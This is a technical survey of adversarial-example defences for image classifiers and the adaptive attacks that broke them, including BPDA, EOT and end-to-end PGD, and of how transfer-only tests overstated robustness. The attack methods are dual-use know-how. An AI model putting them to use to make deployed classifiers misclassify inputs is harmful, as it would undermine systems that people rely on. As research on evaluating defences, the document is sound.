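*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Some teams submitted attacks and others submitted classifiers built to withstand them. The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers applied every attack to 5,000 unpublished photographs, at ℓ∞ budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and gave the altered photographs to every defence. Attacks could not inspect or query the defences, so the attacking teams had to compute perturbations on surrogate models they chose themselves.

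A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks that ran without errors. The winning team, from Tsinghua University, correctly labelled 691,044 of 725,000 altered photographs (95.3%).

An average over attacks is a poor guide to robust accuracy, because a weak attack counts as much as a strong one. The competition's average also included targeted attacks, the best of which produced the chosen wrong label only 40% of the time. After the competition, the organisers calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. The winner's was 11.8%, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy at those budgets, and the attack program responsible had no access to the defence. The best defence by this measure kept 53.6%, though its average of 87.2% had put it only in 24th place. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes the network used as a baseline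 defence, also highlights the winner's 11.8%.

### The guided denoiser

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning method. A denoiser is a network that takes an altered image *x*\* and returns an image *x̂* that should resemble the clean original *x*. Engineers usually train it to make the pixels of *x̂* and *x* match. Liao and colleagues tried this first, but at a budget of 4/255 it raised the classifier's accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0%, even though the denoised images were closer to the originals than the attacked images were. The perturbation that remained was small, but it grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the label.

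They therefore trained the denoiser to match what the classifier computes from the two images:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \|\hat{x} - x\|_1 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{guided}} = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here *f*ₗ is the output of a late layer *l* of the classifier, such as the logits, which are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Training updates only the denoiser and leaves the classifier fixed. The trained denoiser removed some of the adversarial noise, but it also added perturbations of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right label. As a result, its output differed from the original image more than the adversarial image did.

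The training set was 30,000 ImageNet photographs, altered in seven ways using single-step and multi-step gradient attacks on Inception v3 and two other undefended networks. The defended classifier was also Inception v3. The table gives its accuracy on 10,000 other photographs when the defence used the logits as its guide.

| Test images | No defence | Pixel-trained denoiser | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
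| Unaltered | 76.7% | 75.3% | 76.2% |
| "White-box" attacks, 4/255 | 14.5% | 20.0% | 75.2% |
| "White-box" attacks, 16/255 | 14.4% | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Attacks computed on Inception v4, 4/255 | 61.2% | 67.5% | 75.1% |
| Attacks computed on Inception v4, 16/255 | 41.0% | 55.7% | 72.2% |

Liao and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker computes it on the "target model", by which they mean Inception v3 without the denoiser. The attacker had all the classifier's weights but no knowledge of the denoiser in front of it, so these figures show that the guided denoiser is nearly immune only to transfer attacks from an undefended surrogate. They concede in a footnote that such attacks should be called oblivious. In their review of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) avoid the ambiguity by recording the attacker's knowledge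 of the classifier and of the detector separately. Under that scheme, the denoiser's test was white-box for the classifier and zero-knowledge for the defence.

The test was also easy because both attacks in the "white-box" rows were among the seven used to produce the training images. The photographs were new to the denoiser, but it had already learned to counter perturbations made by the same attacks on the same surrogates.

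A denoiser of this kind is a neural network, so placing it in front of a classifier gives one longer network, and standard software can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. Uesato and colleagues attacked the defence twice on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, half the smaller budget in the table. The defended system kept 75% accuracy against perturbations computed on the undefended classifier, but 0% when they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network.

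The classifier, denoiser, dataset and budget were the same in both tests. The transfer attack had barely reduced accuracy even though the system had no robustness, so the whole 75% was obscurity, the excess of measured over true robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues point out that this pattern was already known. In 2014 Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio had put an autoencoder, a similar cleaning network, in front of an MNIST classifier. It helped against an unaware attacker, but the combined network was more vulnerable to a white-box attacker than the classifier alone.

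In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) independently broke the denoiser using its released code and trained weights. They applied unmodified PGD end to end with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could also make the system output a randomly chosen wrong label with 100% success. They describe the system they attacked as one denoiser in front of a standard classifier, whereas the competition entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. That larger system is also differentiable end to end, so its design would not stop the same attack.

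*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) describes the other defence that Athalye and Carlini tested. The defence replaces a small number of pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, mostly in areas unlikely to contain the main object, and then smooths the image with a wavelet filter. Prakash and colleagues made this preprocessing non-differentiable because an attacker can easily get past a differentiable preprocessor by computing gradients through it. But their white-box attacker, like the one in the denoiser's test, sees only the classifier's weights. They also did not test PGD, saying that it did not scale well to large images. Athalye and Carlini ran PGD with BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient for the missing one, and reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255. Their targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images, even though an attack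 counted as successful only if the randomised system gave the chosen label at least nine times out of ten.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the denoiser's original claim despite both refutations, describing the defence as improving robustness to white-box as well as black-box attacks.

### Why the unaware attack fails

Write *g* for the preprocessor, *f* for the classifier and *L* for the loss. An end-to-end attack follows the gradient

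$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

where *J*_g(*x*) is the matrix that records how each output value of *g* responds to each input value. The unaware attacker follows the gradient of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) instead. This leaves out the matrix, and it evaluates the classifier at the image *x* when the classifier will in fact receive *g*(*x*). If the preprocessor happens to cancel the perturbations that this procedure produces, the loss rises steadily on the attacker's own computer while the loss of the defended system stays where it was. The surrogate lacks the very component that does the defending, so its gradient carries no information about how to get past that component.

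Such a system can resist one attacker and remain fragile, even with a simple preprocessor that reduces each colour value to 3 bits, leaving eight possible levels. If the program rounds down, all values from 96 to 127 end up at the same level. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and an attacker following the bare classifier's gradient lowers a value from 120 to 112. The rounding erases that change, but if the attacker had raised the value to 128, the rounding would have turned a change of 8 into one of at least 32. If the values are evenly spread, about half of them are close enough to the edge of a level to be pushed across it in one direction or the other. An attacker who knows about the rounding can concentrate on those values.

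*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* tests five transformations: bit-depth reduction, cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation (which keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture that fits them) and image quilting (which rebuilds the picture from a store of a million small patches of clean images). When the classifier was trained on ordinary images and the attacks were computed on it without the transformation, accuracy under attack was 40–60% with averaging over random crops and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. Retraining the classifier on transformed images greatly improved the results.

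The same experiments also show that attacks become more effective as the surrogate comes closer to the target. In these attacks, the ℓ2 size of the change averaged 0.06 of the ℓ2 size of the image. A retrained ResNet-50 with quilting classified about 70% of unaltered images correctly. Four attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 64–66%. The same attacks computed on the retrained network, but without the quilting step, reduced it to 31–40%. Giving the surrogate the right weights therefore removed about half of the apparent robustness, even though the defence was unchanged and the attacker still did not know that it existed.

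Athalye and colleagues added the missing transformation to the attack. The strongest transformations are both random and non-differentiable, so the team combined BPDA with EOT, which averages gradients over the random choices. The strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0% at a relative distance of 0.01, a sixth of the distance in the experiments above. This comparison is less direct than the one for the guided denoiser because the team used a different classifier, Inception v3, but they had first reproduced the published results on it.

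For JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image, Uesato and colleagues did hold everything else fixed. On ImageNet at 2/255, compression at quality 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 0% to 15% under a strong transfer attack from the undefended classifier. When they attacked compression and classifier together with SPSA, which needs only the system's outputs and no gradients, accuracy fell to 0%. This 15-point gap is much smaller than the denoiser's 75 points because the transfer attack was already fairly effective. Transfer attacks may do very different amounts of damage to two defences even when the attacker knows equally little about both, so ranking defences by transfer accuracy partly ranks them by how much they differ from the undefended classifier.

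### What the transfer results did establish

The transfer figures correctly measured protection against attackers who do not know about the defence. Uesato and colleagues count the guided denoiser as progress against attackers without access, and Kurakin and colleagues say that preprocessing can work in practice in that setting but fail against an attacker who knows about it. A website that receives adversarial images made to fool well-known public classifiers would misclassify fewer of them with the denoiser.

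That protection lasts only while the attacker is unaware of the defence. The guided denoiser won a public competition, and its designers published the method, the code and the trained weights, so an attacker who reads the paper knows about the defence, unlike the attacker in the experiment. Athalye and Carlini add that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. They say that Carlini and Wagner introduced the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences fail even against it. Researchers then began to cite robustness to this attacker as an achievement.

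### Ten detectors under three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017) introduced testing with unaware and then aware attackers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved difficult, so several groups had tried to detect and reject them instead, which seemed easier. The paper tested ten of the proposed detectors against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and all its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and the training procedure but not the parameters or the exact training data, so it trains a copy of the whole defence and transfers perturbations from that copy.

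All three attackers run the C&W attack under the ℓ2 distance, with a chosen wrong label *t*. They minimise

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ is the logit for class *i* and the constant *c* balances the two aims. With κ = 0 the attack stops as soon as *t* narrowly wins. A larger κ makes it continue until *t* leads by a margin, which gives a high-confidence adversarial example.

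An attacker with full knowledge must deceive the classifier and the detector at once. When the detector is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merge the two into a single classifier *G* with one more class than before. The *N* ordinary classes keep their logits from the classifier, and the extra class, "adversarial", receives

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

*Z*_F stands for the classifier's logits and *Z*_D for the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies an image as adversarial. If the highest ordinary logit is 10, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 15, so *G* chooses the extra class. A score of −0.5 gives it a logit of 5, so *G* keeps the classifier's label. Any image that *G* assigns to class *t* therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector, and the attacker can run the usual attack on *G*.

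This attack has no fixed budget, so its success rate and the distance it needs both matter. Without a detector, the mean distance on MNIST was 2.05 for an attacker with full access and 5.1 for a transfer attack. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.169 with full access.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Full knowledge | Design known, parameters unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier, MNIST | 98.5% of examples detected | 100% success, mean distance 2.26 | 98% success, mean distance 5.3 |
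| Disagreement between randomised runs (dropout), MNIST | 75% detected | 98% success, mean distance 3.68 | 98% success, mean distance 4.23 |
| Separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Detector evaded, mean distance 0.227 | 98% success (measured on MNIST) |

The top row separates the effect of transfer from the effect of not knowing about the defence. The unaware attacker and the attacker who knew the design both worked on a surrogate, without the target's parameters. The detector caught nearly all of the unaware attacker's examples and almost none of the informed attacker's. Transfer requires a larger change to the image even without the detector, which raised the distance by only 4%. A transfer attack can therefore be informative if the surrogate includes the defence.

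Even an attack designed with knowledge of the defence can be weak and overstate robustness. The dropout detector runs the network about 30 times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it through a merged classifier like *G*, and the detector caught 60% of the examples. They found the optimisation had failed because the detector computes its uncertainty from probabilities, which can vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of *c* suited the whole search. They then dropped the merged classifier and summed the ordinary loss ℓ over many fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off. An image that fools every copy produces consistent outputs, so the detector accepts it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

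Carlini and Wagner consider dropout randomization the only one of the ten detection methods they tested that they did not completely break. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to change images about five times as much to evade it, by a mean distance of 1.1, but the changes were still invisible to a person.

By their count, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. The designers had mostly tested against weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The inner-layer detector caught 99% of examples from such attacks but only 81% from the stronger one, and it also rejected 28% of natural images. The first stage of another detector, which analysed statistical patterns in the hidden layers, had caught 80% of examples with no false alarms in the original test. Against the stronger attack on MNIST, it caught 62%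 with 37% false alarms. A statistical test for comparing whole sets of images failed to distinguish 100 adversarial digits from 100 natural ones.

Several detectors worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. One looked for unusual values in an image's least important statistical components. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST these components mostly describe the border, which is black in nearly all natural digits but slightly altered in typical adversarial ones. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared. Another detector, which estimated how typical an image's internal features were for its class, did even worse on CIFAR-10 and rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

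Later cases fall on both sides of this divide. A PixelCNN is a network that estimates how probable an image is among natural images, measured in bits per colour value, with fewer bits meaning more probable. Yang Song and colleagues had proposed to flag improbable images as adversarial. In a replication on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Uesato and colleagues set the threshold at 4.68 bits, well above the natural average of 3.02. This rejected 1% of natural images and caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples from an unaware PGD attack. They then added the PixelCNN's penalty for improbable images to the attacker's objective:

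$$\min_{x'}\ J_{\text{adv}}(x') + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{CNN}}(x')$$

*J*_adv falls as the classifier comes to favour a wrong label, and ℓ_CNN falls as the image becomes more probable. With the same threshold, the detector now caught 0% of the new adversarial examples. The PixelCNN assigned them even higher probabilities than it assigned to the photographs the attack started from.

The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure derived from the distances between an input and its neighbours, can be evaded without such a redesign of the attack. Its proposers had tried an adaptive attack, which failed, and concluded that the detector was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues found that it misses high-confidence adversarial examples, even when an unaware attacker computes them on the bare classifier, so raising κ is enough to evade it.

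### Detection claims that imply too much

The belief that detection is much easier than correct classification made figures such as 99.7% look reasonable. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely tied. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the unaltered image with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

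1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved a clean image *x* by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because *x* is within range and the detector accepts it. The image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and therefore at most ε from *x*. The detector never accepts an image under a wrong label within ε of *x*, so the returned label is correct.

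This turns a claim about detection into a claim about classification, for which much better benchmarks exist. The detector's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus its false alarms, its missed examples and the classifier's ordinary errors. If the PixelCNN detector's figures held against every attack, and the classifier misclassified 5% of clean images, robust accuracy at 8/255 would be at least 100 − 1 − 0.3 − 5, or about 94%. That implies a classifier with about 94% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best one that Tramèr knew of, trained without extra data, had about 79%, so a reader could have doubted the detector's figures before anyone designed an attack.

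Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One had a claimed robustness of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. He attributes most of these figures to evaluations that used fixed attacks and ignored the detector.

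Step 2 requires an infeasible search, so a good detector might exist without giving anyone a usable classifier. Tramèr accepts this and does not claim to have refuted any detector. He argues that the construction uses no training data beyond what the detector used, and that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones. Nobody has shown how to make up for this shortfall with more computing at test time.

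Certified results, which cannot overstate robustness, fit the argument closely. Of the certified defences cited, the best classifier guarantees 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the best detector guarantees 37% at 8/255. When the budgets are doubled, the classifier guarantees 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

One of the 12 suspicious claims came from an evaluation that included adaptive attacks. The claim implied at least 74% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. This distance is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed to make changes this large can usually replace one digit with another.

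## Standard gradient attacks that the defence leads astray

The guided denoiser failed when an attacker ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network. With some other defences, the same attack finds few adversarial examples because the gradient is zero, random or wrong. The measured accuracy then stays high even though the attacker has every weight and attacks the whole system. Defensive distillation was an early example.

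### Defensive distillation

The last step of most classifiers is the softmax, which turns the logits *z* into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature *T*:

$$\text{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature draws the probabilities together, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) builds a defence on this:

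1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as *T* = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and classify new images with the second network.

Defensive distillation's designers reasoned that attacks exploit large gradients, so a smoother network with smaller gradients should resist them. Their tests seemed to support this. They used JSMA, an attack that follows gradients to pick a few pixels and turns those fully on or off. On MNIST, its success rate fell from 91% at distillation temperature *T* = 1 to 0.5% at *T* = 100.

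*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the effect to the size of the logits. Training at *T* = 100 divides every logit by 100, and the network compensates by making them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At test time, the logits are no longer divided by 100. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the second class gets a probability of 0.7%. With logits of 500 and 0, it gets about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is stored as zero because the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). If the first class is the true one, these two vectors are now identical, so the gradient is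 exactly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the input that the attacker computes from it.

The label depends only on which logit is largest, so dividing all the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing any label or removing any adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner added this division to the JSMA attack, along with two smaller changes to how it picks pixels. The original attack produced the chosen wrong label on 0.45% of images, and the modified attack did so on 96.4%, changing about 36 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they caution that they had tuned it for distilled ones.

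Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the C&W attacks, which compute their loss from the logits rather than the softmax output. These attacks succeeded on every image tested against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distance they needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, an increase Carlini and Wagner call marginal. Dividing the logits by *T* did not make the fast gradient sign method effective, and they say they cannot explain why.

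An attacker can also get round distillation without using the target's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which shares several authors with the distillation paper, describes an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's outputs and computes single-step perturbations on it. The perturbations fooled networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, although the same single-step attack failed when computed directly on the target. The proposed explanation is that distillation flattens the target near its training images, whereas the surrogate is an ordinary network with ordinary gradients. The paper calls the general problem gradient masking. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) conceded that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

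Transfer attacks can overstate robustness less than white-box attacks do. Against a distilled network, the transfer attack gave the more accurate figure, even though it required less access to the model.

### The defences at ICLR 2018

By 2018 most designers were testing against iterative gradient attacks, and gradient masking had become more varied. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them depended on gradient masking, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly, within each paper's threat model.

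"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes gradient masking that a network learns in training from gradient masking that follows from the defence's design, and calls the second kind obfuscated gradients. Obfuscated gradients come in three forms. A gradient is *shattered* when it does not exist or is incorrect, because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable. It is *stochastic* when the defence draws random numbers at test time, so each run gives a different gradient. It *vanishes or explodes* when the defence runs a long loop before classifying, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000.

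The table omits two of the seven defences, the input transformations and the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, whose failures were described earlier. The re-evaluations used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), except on MNIST, where they used ℓ2 distance.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
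| Stochastic activation pruning, CIFAR-10 | Switches off neurons at random | Single-step attacks only | 0% (2018), 0.1% (2020) |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generator | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
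| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Trains on PGD examples | 46% | 47% |

### A differentiable stand-in for the broken step

The remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network: a forward pass that produces the output and the loss, and a backward pass that works out, layer by layer, how the loss depends on the input. BPDA uses the real defence on the forward pass and a smooth substitute for it on the backward pass. At each step of PGD, the attacker does the following:

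1. Run the current image through the real preprocessor *g* and the classifier *f*, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through *f* as usual.
3. On reaching *g*, use the derivative of a differentiable function that resembles it.
4. Take the PGD step, pull the image back into the budget and start again.

Most preprocessors return an image close to the one they receive, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. That gives

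$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The unaware attacker of the previous section also ignored the preprocessor's derivative, but took the gradient at *x*. BPDA takes it at *g*(*x*), the image that the classifier receives, so each step takes into account what the preprocessor did to the last one. Athalye and colleagues found this essential. When they used the substitute on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, which is in effect a transfer attack from a model without the defence, the attack had no effect on PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

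The linear target from earlier has the score 4*a* − 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* − 1, and a positive score means the right label. Suppose a preprocessor now rounds each value to the nearest 0.1. The image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) still scores 1, and the budget is again 0.2. Rounding removes a small change to any of the values, such as from 0.5 to 0.51, so the gradient is zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original image however many steps it takes. The measured robust accuracy on a test set of such images would be 100%.

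With the identity as a substitute for rounding, the gradient is (4, −3, 2, 1) at every step. The attacker lowers *a*, *c* and *d* and raises *b*, here by 0.04 at a time:

| Step | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54, 0.46, 0.46) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58, 0.42, 0.42) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0 |
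| 3 | (0.38, 0.62, 0.38, 0.38) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.34, 0.66, 0.34, 0.34) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3) | −1 |
| 5 | (0.30, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3) | −1 |

The first step achieves nothing, but the attack continues in the same direction and the score ends at −1. True robust accuracy on such images is zero. Starting ordinary PGD from a random point inside the budget would not help, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the image stays where it started. About 6% of those starting points are already adversarial by chance.

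Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate version of the same idea. With ten levels, a colour value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, one digit for each threshold. The hope was to break the near-linear behaviour that makes small changes add up. Since the encoding has no gradient, its designers wrote an attack of their own for it. This attack left 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% when they also used it for adversarial training. For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp:

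$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

where *l* is the number of levels and *k*/*l* the threshold. Accuracy with the encoding alone fell to 0%. With adversarial training it fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without any encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had learned to withstand only that.

The original paper already contained evidence against its claim of 80% accuracy under attack. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network had reduced accuracy to 67%, so the claim was at least 13 points too high.

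### Averaging over the randomness

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resize each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a zero-filled 331-by-331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second of 107 in the NIPS competition that the guided denoiser won.

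Unlike the denoiser's designers, they tested attackers who knew about the defence. Against a C&W attack that did not account for the defence, the defended Inception v3 network kept 96.9% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Their strongest attack, computed against a fixed collection of patterns, reduced this to 32.8%. They ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge.

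An attacker does not need all of them. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) aims at the average output over the random transformations *t*, and a sample is enough to estimate its gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

1. Draw *k* transformations at random.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image through each of them.
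3. Average the *k* gradients and take one PGD step.
4. Draw new transformations for the next step.

Suppose that raising a colour value would increase the loss under 60% of the transformations and reduce it by the same amount under the other 40%. An attacker who draws one transformation steps the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging over 100 draws cuts this to about 2%. Fresh draws also matter. Athalye and colleagues found that the 32.8% attack had overfitted to its fixed collection of transformations. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

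Stochastic activation pruning puts the randomness inside the network. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) takes a trained network, switches off some neurons at random each time it classifies, and scales up the survivors to compensate. In each layer, the program makes *r* random draws, and the chance of drawing neuron *j* is proportional to the size of its output *h*ⱼ. The neuron survives if at least one draw picks it:

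$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^{r}$$

The designers had evaluated the defence with a single gradient step, which follows only one random gradient when the network is random. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and reported 0% accuracy.

That result was wrong because it came from attacking a different model, as Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, a joint note by a designer of the defence and one of its attackers. The defence averages its output over many random runs, but Carlini's re-implementation left this out. The recommended value of *r* is the number of neurons in the layer, but without the averaging he had to double it to keep accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the recommended setting switches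 off an average neuron 37% of the time and the doubled one only 14%, so the attack faced a much weaker defence.

Against the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 runs, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tried perturbations from the undefended network, which succeeded 70% of the time. Since the undefended network's gradients worked better than the defence's own, they used BPDA, keeping the pruning on the forward pass and omitting it on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. They warn that BPDA often makes attacks worse, because it follows a gradient known to be incorrect. They also note that the mistake was found only because both papers had released their code.

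An attack gives an upper bound on robustness only for the model the attacker ran, and a re-implementation may be a different model. The published conclusion about this defence was correct, but for two years it rested on an experiment that did not support it.

### Changing the variable

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both search for a clean-looking image before classifying. PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, the same kind of network as in the detector described earlier, to find the most probable image within the budget around the input. Its designers dismissed end-to-end attacks because the gradient would vanish passing back through this search and would require too much computation. But the search's output stays close to its input, so an attacker can treat the search as the identity function on the backward pass. This form of BPDA reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially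 trained classifier made it no more robust.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator *G*, a network that turns a short list of random numbers *z* into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image *x*, the defence searches for the *z* whose image *G*(*z*) is closest to *x*, then passes *G*(*z*) to the classifier. The search takes many gradient steps from several random starting points.

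Athalye and colleagues propose a change of variables for such loops. The attacker finds a differentiable function *h* whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and then searches over *z* instead of *x*. The gradient passes through *h* once and never enters the loop. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of *h* is the generator itself:

$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

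This is the C&W objective again, with *G*(*z*) as the altered image. The search succeeded on every image. The mean distance was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier without the defence.

These images would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, which would return them unchanged. The real system's search is imperfect and changes them slightly, which is enough to undo the attack. The team then used BPDA against the real system and reduced accuracy only to 55%. This is the partial break among the seven they counted. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining 55% was robustness, and a defence that depends on errors in its own search is awkward to rely on.

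Adversarial training held up under the same scrutiny. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, in line with its designers' own figures. They said in their conference talk that they had not been able to break it. The claim for the ninth defence, a variant called cascade adversarial training, also held, though it was only 15% at half the perturbation budget. The designers of both had already run strong iterative attacks, and their defences have no step that hides the gradient.

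### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that a working gradient attack should not produce, which can help an evaluator notice a failing attack without first finding a better one. The rounded linear classifier shows four of them.

| Result | Why it points to a failing attack | Rounded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck | Absent, as both return the original image |
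| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | Perturbations from the classifier without rounding reach a score of −1 and PGD stays at 1 |
| An unlimited budget leaves accuracy above zero | The attacker could replace the image with one of another class | PGD still returns the original image |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | A guided search should do better than an unguided one | A hundred random guesses find one with a probability of 99.8% |
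| A larger budget does not increase success | It includes every image that the smaller budget allowed | PGD fails at every budget |

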